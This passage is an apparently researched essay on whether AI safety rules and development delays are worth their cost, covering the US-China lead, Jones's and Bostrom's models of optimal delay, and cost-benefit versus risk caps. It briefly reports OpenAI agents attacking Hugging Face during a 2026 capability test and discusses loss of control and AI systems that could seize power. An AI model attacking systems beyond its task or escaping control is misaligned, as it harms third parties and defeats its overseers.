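The formula works only for precautions that cost money. A developer can't recover lost time by spending more, so a rule that holds each model for three months could set it back by up to three months, however cheap the tests are. For a single company, that could be its whole lead over its closest rival. Wilson's estimate leaves out delay. Alexander's 1% includes some, but only as much as his contacts expected from light rules.

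The loss of competitiveness also depends on what the rule delays. Wilson points out that American defence and intelligence agencies can use a model before the public does, so testing before public release needn't weaken the armed forces. The developer could also keep using the model internally to build the next one. It would lose sales, and might therefore have less computing power later, but the country's best AI would hardly be less advanced. A limit on training or research, by contrast, would slow progress on the most advanced models, released or not.

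Security against state-backed thieves is probably the most burdensome precaution anyone has seriously proposed. Karnofsky thought Anthropic might have to stop development for years to achieve it, a loss that can't be measured as a percentage of a training budget. Weaker security measures are much less burdensome, and they protect a developer's lead, because a rival that steals a model avoids the whole cost of training it.

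### How long an American lead lasts

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, makes the fullest argument against the idea that safety rules hurt a country's competitiveness too much. He describes a belief he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", whose supporters think that every month gained does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight, so rules should wait until the country has an unassailable lead. Abiri replies that this makes sense only if a lead gained by deregulating will last, safety rules slow developers enough to matter, and the security gained by arriving first outweighs the dangers of rushing.

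His evidence about the lead comes largely from comparisons between models. On Arena, a website where people see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese model fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in about a year. Throughout, the United States had roughly ten times China's computing power, and in 2024 it attracted $109 billion of private AI investment, compared with China's $9.3 billion.

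Abiri's explanation is that knowledge spreads quickly. Developers publish models and methods, researchers change jobs, and hackers steal secrets. Copying also gets cheaper. The Chinese company DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 model in early 2025 after spending about $6 million on training, though Abiri accepts that the full cost of development was probably much higher. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, add that o1 helped DeepSeek even though OpenAI said little about its methods, because it proved that letting an AI system reason at length before answering would work. DeepSeek released its own version four months later.

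More recent figures don't continue the downward trend. Stanford HAI calls the gap "effectively closed" and reports that American and Chinese models have traded the lead several times since early 2025. But it also had the best American model 2.7% ahead in March 2026, slightly more than Abiri's last figure.

These percentages are hard to interpret because Arena scores work like chess ratings, in which only the difference between two ratings is meaningful. According to Fortune (2026), GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points in May 2023, while the best Chinese model had fewer than 1,000. If the American model leads by 300 points, voters would prefer its answer about 85% of the time. A lead of 2.7% on a rating of, say, 1,500 is about 40 points, at which they would prefer it about 56% of the time.

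So people who use these models for everyday questions can barely tell one country's models from another's, but they may not notice a difference that matters a great deal in hacking or AI research. An estimate in months is more useful for judging a delay, and ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind. Both findings can be true, since a model could be half a year behind and still please most users almost as well as a leading one.

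Both findings support Abiri's claim that leads in AI models last for months, not decades. A lead in hardware may last longer. Arbel and Tokson concede that a few countries have kept their lead in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines for decades, because both technologies depend on factories, huge investment and skills that are hard to write down. Anthropic likewise says in its scenarios for 2028 that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and mostly need to avoid squandering it. But testing rules for developers don't threaten that lead, and dropping the rules would do little to extend it.

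### Whether regulation slows developers

Abiri also argues that good regulation needn't slow developers much and may help them. He is right that China regulates AI, although some American opponents of safety rules describe it as an unregulated rival. Since 2023, China has required security assessments and filings for generative AI services, and 346 services had registered by March 2025. But Chinese officials use these rules partly to control political content, so the rules are weak evidence that China would accept similar delays to prevent a catastrophe.

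Several of Abiri's other examples support his case less than he suggests. Baidu held back its ERNIE Bot for about six months while regulators completed their assessment. Abiri mentions this to show that China has real rules, but it also shows that an assessment can last as long as the American lead. However, he adds that most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks, once the paperwork was standard.

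Drug regulation raises the same problem. After Congress began reforming the US Food and Drug Administration in 1992, the agency's median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9. A well-funded regulator with fixed deadlines can work faster than a poorly organised one. But even the faster review takes longer than American AI developers' lead of six or seven months, and it doesn't include the clinical trials beforehand.

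Britain's financial regulator lets new firms test their products under supervision in a "sandbox". Those firms received authorization in 40% less time than usual, and those that successfully completed the tests attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. The successful firms may have been better to begin with. Abiri also cites a survey in which investors asked for clear rules, but it was about digital assets, not AI.

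He admits that bad regulation can be very expensive. By one estimate he cites, the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened American banking rules, cost banks more than $50 billion a year, and small banks suffered most. He concludes that the design of rules matters more than whether a country has them. That seems fair for the rules he discusses, but it doesn't help a government decide what to do about a precaution that works only by taking time.

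### The comparison with environmental rules

Much of the research on whether regulation hurts competitiveness deals with pollution. In 1995 the economists Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued that well-designed environmental rules lead companies to look harder at how they work, and that the improvements they find can recover part of the cost of complying, or even more than the full cost. This is now known as the Porter hypothesis.

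Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato reviewed the evidence on environmental rules in 2017. As Abiri summarises their review, these rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can encourage companies to invent cleaner technology. This is a good answer to anyone who expects regulation to ruin an industry. But because a small cost is still a cost, the review supports the claim that rules are affordable more than the claim that they pay for themselves.

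Some AI safety work does resemble Porter's case. Customers want a model that follows instructions, and protecting a model's weights from theft also keeps a developer's secrets from competitors. A rule requiring more of this work might cost developers little in the end, and could help those who had neglected it. Alexander even thinks modest safety rules could help the United States against China, because SB 53 makes developers describe how they protect their models and chip tracking would make smuggling harder.

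The comparison is much weaker for delays. Abiri credits California's zero-emission vehicle mandate with starting the electric car revolution and producing Tesla. California adopted the mandate in 1990, thirteen years before Tesla started. An AI developer with a six-month lead can't wait that long, as a car industry can, for an innovation to make up for the burden of a rule.

Car rules also bind foreign competitors. A Japanese manufacturer has to meet California's standards to sell cars there, so the standards don't disadvantage American companies in that market. An American AI rule could likewise bind Chinese developers that sell to Americans. But it wouldn't affect the models that the Chinese government uses for its army or that Chinese companies use for their own research, which are the uses that worry people who talk about a race.

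### Does arriving first make a country safer?

Abiri attacks the remaining assumption, that a country gains more security by reaching the frontier first than it loses by hurrying. He looks at dangers over three periods. In the near term, he worries most about propaganda and cyberattacks, and argues that deregulation removes the defences against them. In May 2023, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly sent share prices down. Labels that show where an image came from would make such fakes easier to catch, but he thinks companies will adopt them properly only if the law requires it.

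He fears that over the following years AI will help small groups make biological weapons, and that deregulation would remove safeguards such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Beyond that, he expects countries that race towards AGI to give up the means of keeping it under human control.

Defences that work against anybody's AI are worth keeping. A company that screens DNA orders can stop a terrorist whether the instructions came from an American or a Chinese model. Safeguards built into American models protect the public less completely, since a rival without them may offer similar abilities half a year later. But that delay gives hospitals, banks and governments time to prepare, and American companies give up little competitiveness to gain it.

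However, the assumption is about which of two dangers is greater, and showing that one is serious doesn't settle that. Someone who thinks that China would use a lead to dominate other countries might accept everything Abiri says about the risks of haste and still prefer them to the risk of a Chinese lead. Pete Hegseth, Trump's defence secretary, made the comparison openly in remarks on military AI that Arbel and Tokson quote, saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

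### Why a short lead could still decide the outcome

A defender of racing can also reply that a lead doesn't need to last if it comes at the right moment. The usual candidate is the point when AI systems take over most of the work of improving AI, often called recursive self-improvement.

The same delay leaves a developer further behind when progress is faster. Suppose the best model's ability, on some invented scale, doubles every year. A rival six months behind has about 71% of the leader's ability. If AI then does the research and ability doubles every two months, a rival six months behind has only 12.5%. At the speed METR found at Anthropic, a six-month lead already covers about as much progress as a one-year lead did in 2025.

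Abiri's figures on how quickly rivals catch up come from a period when people did nearly all of the research, so they can't rule this out. Chinese developers could also study what American companies released during that period. A developer that used its best model only internally would be harder to follow, though not impossible if spies could get in.

One of Arbel and Tokson's two answers is that the improvement would probably not stay exponential, because returns usually diminish and chips, factories and electricity would become the bottleneck. The rival would then catch up soon after its own systems began improving themselves. This answer depends on the bottleneck slowing the leader early, while the rival is still close. If progress runs for a year or more before the bottleneck appears, the leader could be far ahead for most of that time.

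Arbel and Tokson also argue that to turn such a lead into a permanent win, a country would have to conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research or threaten it into permanent submission. China has nuclear weapons, and many of its nuclear systems aren't connected to networks that an AI could attack. If China expected to lose these weapons, it might strike first. They therefore think even a successful race could end in war, and that politicians who talk of winning should say whether they mean domination.

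This is a strong reply to "winning" in that sense, but a lead could be useful without conquest. The leading country might use better AI to find weaknesses in its own computer systems before a rival did, or to negotiate from a stronger position. Arbel and Tokson agree that an American lead is worth having. They object when people who talk of a race treat that lead as a reason to skip the ordinary cost-benefit analysis that governments apply to drugs and cars, so on this point they are defending balancing.

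The possibility of self-improvement also makes haste more dangerous. If a six-month lead could bring a great advantage while AI is improving itself, six more months of safety work could prevent a great disaster, and a country gains nothing by building AI first if it then loses control of it. The argument therefore makes both the lead and the delay more valuable, and doesn't show that speed should take priority.

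### Two American arguments about China

Trump and Amodei both say that the United States must stay ahead of China, but they draw different conclusions. In its AI Action Plan, which Arbel and Tokson quote, the administration describes "a race to achieve global dominance" and promises to remove barriers to innovation. Vance has warned that if Americans paused for safety, they could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." When Amodei, Altman and others called for a slower pace in September 2026, Trump dismissed the efforts as a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China eclipse the United States, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026).

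On this view, almost any slowdown is a loss, and a bigger lead is always better. The administration hasn't followed this view consistently. In June it made Anthropic withdraw two new models because hackers might misuse them, which suggests it will give up some speed when it takes a danger seriously.

Amodei is no less worried about China. In January he called it the country most likely to surpass the United States in AI and wrote that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me" (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). But in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he also calls it reckless to build the technology too fast. He wants to deny China advanced chips and the machines that make them, so that the American lead stays large enough to allow some delay for safety. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also asked Washington to stop chip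 smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants better protection against theft, and measures against rivals who train their models on the outputs of American ones without permission.

Amodei's position makes better sense of the lead than Trump's, since a lead does little for safety if nobody may ever use it for that purpose. But if China kept up its present pace, a six-month lead would allow the United States at most six months of delay, whether it stopped for six months or worked at half speed for a year. Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. By his own estimate, American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so the lead alone can't provide that much time.

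Chinese developers would have to slow down as well, either because they agreed to or because they had less to copy. If ChinaTalk is right, holding back American models would slow Chinese developers considerably, and the United States could accept a longer delay than the simple sum implies. Arbel and Tokson report that Anthropic documented more than 16 million exchanges in which DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies used some 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train on its models' answers. An American developer that releases a better model sooner therefore also gives its rivals a better model to train on.

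If American developers slowed down or paused, Chinese developers could keep learning from the models Americans had already released. After catching up, they could continue on their own, though probably more slowly. A delay of a few months might therefore reduce the American lead only slightly, but a pause of several years that China didn't join would very likely end it.

### How Beijing answered

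Reactions to the September appeals gave some indication of whether China might slow down too. Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger for the United States and the world", but also that pacing AI globally would need China's cooperation. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to The Korea Times. The state-run newspaper Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" packed with measures to contain China.

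John Strand, who owns a security company, took the exchange as a sign that calls for a slowdown would achieve little. He told TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* that each side will slow down only if it believes the other will too, and that the world's two strongest powers both have enormous reasons to keep going.

Beijing's answer is weaker evidence than that. Guo objected to the confrontation and Global Times to the export controls, which any Chinese government would oppose, and neither, as reported, rejected a joint slowdown. Chinese leaders also worry about AI. The same weekend, Chen Yixin, a top security official, published an essay warning that AI in the hands of hostile forces could threaten China's political security and critical infrastructure. He also accused "certain nations", meaning the United States, of using their advantage in AI to hold back others.

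Chen's fears are much like Amodei's with the countries reversed. Arbel and Tokson call this a security dilemma, in which each country's defensive measures look to the other like preparations for attack. This is a problem for Amodei's plan because the chip controls would give the United States more time to slow down by itself but also make it harder to persuade China to slow down too. He needs China's agreement to get more time than the US lead can provide, so the controls may take away some of the delay they are meant to make possible.

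### The measures that are really in dispute

A government can decide whether to require tests, published policies, incident reports and audits without settling any of these arguments about China. Suppose these duties add $250 million to the cost of a $25 billion model, which is the 1% that Alexander's contacts suggested. If a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage, the duties are worth having as long as they lower its probability by at least one in 4,000. The United States would lose a few days of its lead. Anyone who balances safety against competitiveness should therefore support the duties, unless they think the tests are useless or the danger is close to zero.

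Alexander suggests that people may still oppose light rules because they see them as the start of a movement that will later ask for heavy ones, and want to stop it early. He thinks stricter rules could slow American AI substantially one day, perhaps when China has solved its chip shortage and the United States has a smaller lead. That is a reason to debate stricter rules when someone proposes them, but it doesn't mean that requiring incident reports would slow American AI much.

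The harder choices are about delays of many months, limits on the speed of AI research, and security that could stop a foreign intelligence service. People who agree on every figure for tests and paperwork can still disagree about these, depending on how likely they think a catastrophe is, how much they value a few months' lead, and whether they think China would slow down too. Security against foreign spies is a hard choice even for people who care only about beating China, because building it might take longer than the whole American lead, but without it China could steal the model and erase that lead.

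## What would be lost by developing AI more slowly?

Around 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year, most of them from disease and ageing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) cites the daily figure in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* in support of building AI that could do medical research far better than people can. If advanced AI could eventually prevent a tenth of these deaths, each year of delay would mean about six million more deaths, and many more people would stay ill or poor longer than necessary.

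Slower AI development could delay new medical treatments. Critics of balancing can't dismiss that loss as easily as lost revenue, because it falls on patients rather than shareholders. Holding every developer to the same rule wouldn't prevent it, since patients wait just as long when all developers slow down together. But the size of the loss depends on what AI would achieve, and a delay might also save lives by making AI safer.

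### How much danger is faster growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how long a society should use an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill them all.

The society chooses T, the number of years for which it uses the AI. Consumption per person grows at a rate g, so it rises from c₀ to c₀e^(gT). Each year of use also carries a risk δ of extinction, so the chance of surviving is e^(−δT). To keep things simple, Jones lets all the growth and danger arrive at once, after which any survivors enjoy the higher consumption for ever. The society picks the T that maximises

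e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)),

where u is the welfare a person gets from a year of life at that level of consumption, and death counts as zero.

Another year of AI is worth having as long as g is greater than δ × v, where v is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so their v is roughly 6. As people get richer, v rises because they have more to lose and need extra money less, so the society should stop when v reaches g/δ.

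In Jones's example, the AI raises consumption growth from the usual American 2% a year to 10%, and the yearly risk of extinction is 1%, a figure he says he made up. With these numbers, the society should use the AI until v has risen from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls, which economists measure with γ (gamma).

If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, and the society should use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and the society should stop after four and a half years, when it is 57% richer and has run a 4% risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is 5, which is already less than 6, so the society shouldn't use the AI at all.

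When γ is 2, welfare also has a ceiling. If a year of life at today's American standard is worth 6, a year with unlimited consumption is worth only 7. So an AI that made everyone infinitely rich would raise the value of each year of life by just a sixth, which doesn't justify much risk of losing all future years.

Longer lives are different because they add years instead of making each year more comfortable. In a second version of the model, the society decides once whether to adopt an AI that carries a single, immediate risk of extinction. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With γ at 2, growth of 10% would justify a risk of up to 4.9%. If the AI also halved the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the limit would rise to 29%. Greater wealth alone would therefore justify only a small risk, so anyone who wants to justify a large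 one needs to show that AI would make lives much longer.

### Never and later

Those limits apply to a choice between adopting AI and never adopting it, whereas a safety condition normally delays adoption. Jones leaves safety research out of his model and accepts that waiting may be best while such research is still lowering the risk.

His formulas can also give the loss from a one-year wait, if ordinary growth of 2% continued in the meantime. The last column of the table gives the reduction in extinction risk that would make up for the wait. The figures are for a small initial risk, and a smaller reduction would be enough if that risk were large.

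| What AI brings | γ | Highest risk worth taking if the alternative is never | Reduction in risk that makes up for a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | about 1 | 35% | 0.7 percentage points |
| 10% growth | 2 | 4.9% | 0.2 points |
| Unlimited consumption | 2 | 7.1% | 0.3 points |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 2 | 29% | 0.7 points |

The last two columns differ so much because a society that waits a year eventually gets nearly all the benefits. In every row, someone who thinks AI carries a 10% risk of extinction, and that a year of safety research would cut this risk by a tenth, should accept the delay, while someone who thinks the research would achieve nothing should reject it.

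Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, added pauses to Jones's model. The original code sometimes missed the best choice. In a corrected version, announced in August 2025, pausing was best in some cases.

### Waiting to learn about harm

Most of the harm AI might do is less drastic than extinction, and people may find out about it gradually. Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) studies how quickly different industries should adopt a new technology while society is still learning about its dangers.

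An invented example shows why it matters whether the harm is reversible. Suppose an industry would gain 4 units in the next year by adopting a new kind of AI, but there is a one-in-ten chance that the AI will do 50 units of damage. The industry will find out within the year whether the AI is harmful. If it can't undo its decision, adopting now brings an expected loss of 5 for a gain of 4, so it should wait. If it could avoid the damage by going back to its old methods at a cost of 10, the expected loss would be only 1, so it should adopt at once.

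Companies that ignore part of the harm they cause will adopt AI too early. In the irreversible case, if half of the damage falls on other people, a company expects to lose only 2.5 and goes ahead. This is much like the hazard externality among frontier developers, but it applies to the businesses that use AI, which would adopt it too early even if nobody were racing to build it.

Acemoglu and Lensman find that society does best to adopt a new technology gradually, usually starting slowly and speeding up later. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, a faster-improving technology should be adopted more slowly, because there is more to lose by adopting it too soon. Rules that treat every industry alike would help but generally aren't enough. Quartz's article on the research, *The economic case for slowing down AI*, describes the remedy as a tax on machine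 learning combined with restrictions on its use in particular industries.

The economist Joshua Gans, in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), objects that people may learn about a technology's harms only by using it. If so, they learn nothing by waiting, and they generally discover the problems sooner by adopting it faster. Gans also warns that uncertainty about future rules can discourage innovation. He cites a study by Galasso and Luo, who found that companies filed 35% fewer patents on medical implants after facing possible increases in their legal liability.

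In the invented example, Gans's objection is a reason to let one industry go first. That industry expects to lose 1 overall, but the other nine find out whether the AI is safe before they adopt it. So gradual adoption can be better than both waiting and rushing, provided the trial itself can't cause a catastrophe. Gradual adoption works much better for harms such as fraud or bad medical advice than for loss of control over AI.

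### The case for people alive today

Bostrom makes a more radical case for speed than Jones. He asks what would be best for people now alive and leaves the interests of future generations for later work. He compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) to risky surgery for a fatal disease, where refusing the operation isn't safe either because the patient is already dying.

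He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left, and that medicine developed by superintelligence could permanently give them the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds, so they would live for about 1,400 years on average. People would then live longer on average if superintelligence were built than if it were never built, even with a 97% chance that launching it would kill everyone, because 3% of 1,400 years is 42 years. If the new medicine added only 20 years, building it would lengthen the average life only if the chance of killing everyone were below about 33%.

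Bostrom's other calculations, which allow for waiting, are much less reckless than the 97% figure suggests. He assumes that safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year, while about 2.5% of the population dies each year before superintelligence can help them. In his basic model, waiting is worthwhile as long as each further year lowers the chance of catastrophe by roughly two percentage points.

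- If the risk starts at 5% and falls by a tenth each year, the first year of research removes only half a point, so launching at once is best.
- If it starts at 20% and falls at the same rate, the best delay is about eight months.
- If it starts at 50%, the best delay is 9.4 years.

Faster safety research shortens the longest waits because it reduces the risk sooner. If research halved the risk every year, the best delay would be 2.6 years for a starting risk of 20% and 3.9 years for a starting risk of 50%.

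Bostrom's basic formula can support a very long delay, even though his paper reads as a case for speed. If the chance of catastrophe is 75%, as in the AI Futures Project's example, and research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, the formula gives a wait of about 13 years, whereas Amodei has asked for "an extra year or two". So Bostrom and people who want a pause disagree partly about how dangerous AI is.

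### When to pause

Bostrom also thinks that a late pause would achieve more than an early one. His advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth," is that developers should move quickly until they have AI that could do everything people can, then pause before deploying it widely. By then, researchers could study the dangerous system itself and get help from it, instead of guessing about it from weaker ones.

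In his main scenarios, safety research at that point cuts the risk at a rate of 70% a year for almost four months, 25% a year for the next year, and more slowly after that. The best pause usually lasts a few months to 16 months, but it can exceed six years when the risk starts very high and there has been no earlier period of safety research.

Bostrom chose this pattern because it seems plausible to him, and his recommendation largely follows from it. He also places all the danger at the moment of launch. That is hard to accept after the incidents of 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their abilities. A developer could lose control of a powerful system while still studying it. Competition is also fiercest at this stage, and Bostrom concedes that the leader would be only a few months ahead, which limits the time it could use for caution. A country that rushed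 to build powerful AI, planning to pause before launch, might find that nobody was willing to pause.

### Who is missing from the calculation

Bostrom's choice to count only people now alive has drawn the most criticism. Extinction would kill eight billion people and prevent all later generations from existing. In 2003 Bostrom himself argued that even a very long delay could be worthwhile if those generations count and the delay makes extinction less likely.

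Even a little concern for the future changes his results. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a reader supposed that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a 20% starting risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay grew from eight months to 11 years. People alive today could still expect to live about 1,000 years, and the chance of catastrophe at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%.

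The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, adds that the model misrepresents the preferences of even the people it counts. Most of them care about what happens after their death, and he expects few would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He also objects that nobody has asked them, though this objection is more about who may take such a risk than about the size of the benefits. Bostrom does try a version of the model in which people value each extra year of life less than the last, and the best delays become only somewhat longer.

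Bostrom replied to similar criticism on LessWrong that he doesn't see counting only existing people as the whole truth, but as one part of a more plausible view. He also says in the paper that his results don't support any policy by themselves. That is a fair defence of the research, but it also means that nobody should quote the 97% as the risk humanity ought to accept.

But counting future people doesn't settle the matter in favour of delay. While it waited, humanity would remain exposed to other dangers that safe AI might reduce, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighed these dangers against the risk from AI and was surprised at how easily accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity. Jones finds that if AI ends scarcity and halves the death rate, giving the future more weight can even raise the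 acceptable risk above 90%, because future people would live longer too. But that figure again comes from comparing AI adoption with never adopting it. In the same case, reducing the risk by about half a percentage point would make up for a one-year delay.

Waiting would also hurt some people more than others. Old and sick people may die before the benefits arrive, and poor people have more to gain from growth. Bostrom points out that a government that prioritized the worst-off would prefer a shorter delay. Healthy, well-paid policymakers in rich countries lose comparatively little by waiting, so they may accept delay more easily than many of the people they represent.

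### Delays that don't make AI safer

All these calculations assume that a delay would reduce the danger somewhat, but a real delay might not. In Gan's model, slowing down can even increase the danger if safety researchers learn too little in the extra time. Bostrom lists other ways a pause could backfire. It might come so early that people think it pointless and refuse to pause again later, or it might drive the work into secret military projects and less careful countries. Chips and better methods might also accumulate during the pause, making progress more abrupt once the pause ends.

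He also worries that a temporary pause could become permanent. The large numbers in Jones's table matter here. If a one-year pause has a 5% chance of becoming a lasting ban, and AI would bring 10% growth and halve the death rate, the risk of a ban is as bad as an extra 1.5 percentage points of extinction risk. That is about twice the loss from the one-year delay itself. A pause with a fixed end date, or clear conditions for ending it, would do less harm than an open-ended one of the same expected length.

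### What the benefits so far have depended on

Radical life extension would require systems that don't exist yet. Many of the benefits researchers have measured came from older or more specialised AI.

In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support workers whose employer gave them an AI assistant. With the assistant, the workers resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and the least experienced gained the most. The assistant was built on GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Companies without such a tool could get similar gains without anyone training a stronger model.

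Medicine also has some encouraging results. In 2025, Xu and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* on a trial of rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. The company Insilico Medicine had found the drug with the help of AI. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out about 98 millilitres more than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The trial had only 71 patients, so larger ones are needed to show whether the drug works. Insilico used software designed for drug discovery, so a limit on frontier AI needn't have affected this work.

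Bostrom himself doubts that AI just short of superintelligence would quickly reduce deaths, because new treatments have to go through long trials and then reach patients around the world. If medicine is short of trials rather than promising drugs, finding more drugs six months earlier would save few lives.

Newer models do matter for some kinds of work. If AI sped up biology as much as METR thinks it has sped up Anthropic's research, delaying frontier models would hold back cures. But the best evidence of such a speed-up comes from AI research, where faster progress adds to the danger as well as the benefits.

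### Delaying development and delaying use

A limit on training stronger models would still let every hospital, school and business use existing ones. They would lose the improvements from the next models and, after a few years, probably also the cheaper versions of today's abilities that frontier research tends to produce. A rule that makes AI harder to use, such as Colorado's law on automated decisions, delays benefits that are available now and may do nothing about catastrophic risk. Acemoglu and Lensman's research concerns delays in using AI, so it only weakly supports a pause in training.

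Holding back a finished model falls somewhere between the two. The public loses that model's benefits for a few months, but if the developer keeps using it internally, later benefits may arrive with little delay, and so may the danger from the next model.

Anthropic's six-week delay of its next model shows how small the loss from a short delay can be. Even if the delay put off every future benefit of AI by six weeks, which is unlikely while other developers carry on, it would be worthwhile on Jones's figures (with γ at 2 and 10% growth) if it lowered the chance of extinction by about one in 4,400. If AI also halved the death rate, the reduction would need to be about one in 1,300. For Bostrom, who counts only people now alive, it would need to be roughly one in 400.

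A ten-year pause on all frontier development would need a much stronger justification. On Bostrom's assumptions, more than a fifth of the people now alive would die before the pause ended. They would lose whatever superintelligence could have done for them, even if the pause made everyone else much safer.

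## Should a risk of catastrophe be weighed or capped?

All of these calculations about delay start from somebody's estimate of the danger. In Bostrom's model, for example, the best choice can be an immediate launch or a wait of many years, depending on the starting risk. Some critics of balancing think a decision about human survival shouldn't depend on a calculation like this. They would instead cap the risk at a maximum probability of catastrophe that no benefit can justify exceeding.

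They object to cost-benefit analysis, which adds up the gains and losses from a decision and weights each uncertain outcome by its probability. Some risk management specialists share their doubts. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) consider the method poorly suited to safety decisions under great uncertainty, especially when many possible harms are hard to quantify.

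### Whoever supplies the estimate decides

If a release would bring society 100 units of benefit and a catastrophe would do 1,000,000 units of harm, the release breaks even when the probability of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, because the expected harm is then also 100 units. These round numbers are only for easy arithmetic.

If assessors' estimates range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, the expected loss ranges from 10 to 10,000. The most optimistic assessor would approve the release with a comfortable margin, while the most pessimistic would find the risk a hundred times too high. Both calculate correctly, and there is no record of past catastrophes to show which estimate is right, so whoever supplies the estimate determines the decision.

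Weighing can also count against the developer. An official who gave the two extreme estimates equal credence would put the probability at about 1 in 200 and the expected loss at about 5,000, and would refuse the release. Even if the lower estimate were zero, averaging the two would only halve the higher one. So people who weigh honestly, and admit that they don't know the probability, should often be quite cautious. But a company in a hurry can choose the lowest estimate and still claim to have weighed the risks.

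### Mistakes that nobody can correct

Critics of weighing often start by arguing that a catastrophe could be irreversible. Developers make AI systems useful by trial and error, but *The Problem*, an essay by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that nobody can rely on learning from mistakes "when the cost of some mistakes is an extinction event".

Economists reply that a proper cost-benefit analysis already takes this into account. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that keeping options open has value when you expect to learn more later. Suppose the probability of catastrophe in the example is 1 in 20,000. Releasing the model now has an expected gain of 50, so it passes a simple cost-benefit test. But if a year of testing would show for certain whether the model is dangerous, and the delay would cost 10, waiting has an expected gain of almost 90. A proper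 analysis compares releasing now with releasing later, and so favours waiting.

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that regulators who know little about an irreversible harm should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. On this view, irreversibility is a reason to weigh the risk more carefully, but it doesn't show that weighing is the wrong procedure.

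However, the option is valuable only if the tests are informative. MIRI thinks they may not be, because a system that could seize power is in a different situation from any system that developers can safely test. Other safety researchers agree that the first such system has to be safe on the first attempt, but they think earlier experiments can still teach something about it, particularly if capabilities grow gradually. If MIRI is right, a year of testing is much less useful than in the example, and the decision again depends mostly on the original estimate of the danger.

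### Unlikely losses without a limit

A more mathematical objection comes from the economist Martin Weitzman's 2009 "dismal theorem" about climate change. According to the theorem, under some conditions the expected loss from a possible catastrophe has no upper limit, however unlikely the worst outcomes are.

Suppose, for example, that there is a 1 in 10 chance of losing 10, a 1 in 100 chance of losing 100, a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 1,000, and so on for ever. Each possible loss adds 1 to the expected loss, so the total grows without limit. If each tenfold larger loss were instead a hundred times less likely, the amounts added would be 1, then 0.1, then 0.01, and the total would stay below 1.2. Whether the total has a limit depends on how quickly the probabilities shrink as the losses grow.

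Weitzman argued that when people have little evidence, the probabilities of larger and larger losses shrink slowly. People are unsure how widely outcomes might vary as well as which one will occur, and allowing for both raises the probability they assign to extreme outcomes. He also assumed that further losses hurt more as people get poorer, without limit as consumption approaches zero. Taken literally, his theorem implies that society should give up almost everything it has to reduce the danger slightly.

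William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem needs rather special assumptions. Taken literally, it would require society to spend almost everything on preventing asteroid impacts. If the worst possible loss is finite, the expected loss is finite too. In the list above, stopping at a loss of one million gives a total of 6, and stopping at one billion gives 9. Weitzman accepted that losses must have some limit in practice, but pointed out that the answer then depends heavily on where the analyst sets it.

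The theorem isn't of much use to critics of fast AI development. Most of them think the chance of catastrophe is several percent or more, which can justify a great deal of caution by ordinary arithmetic. Someone who invokes unlimited losses from building advanced AI also has to allow for unlimited losses from going without it. If going without it could leave humanity exposed to an equally terrible disaster, both choices have an unlimited expected loss, and comparing expected losses can't decide between them.

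### Who gains and who is at risk

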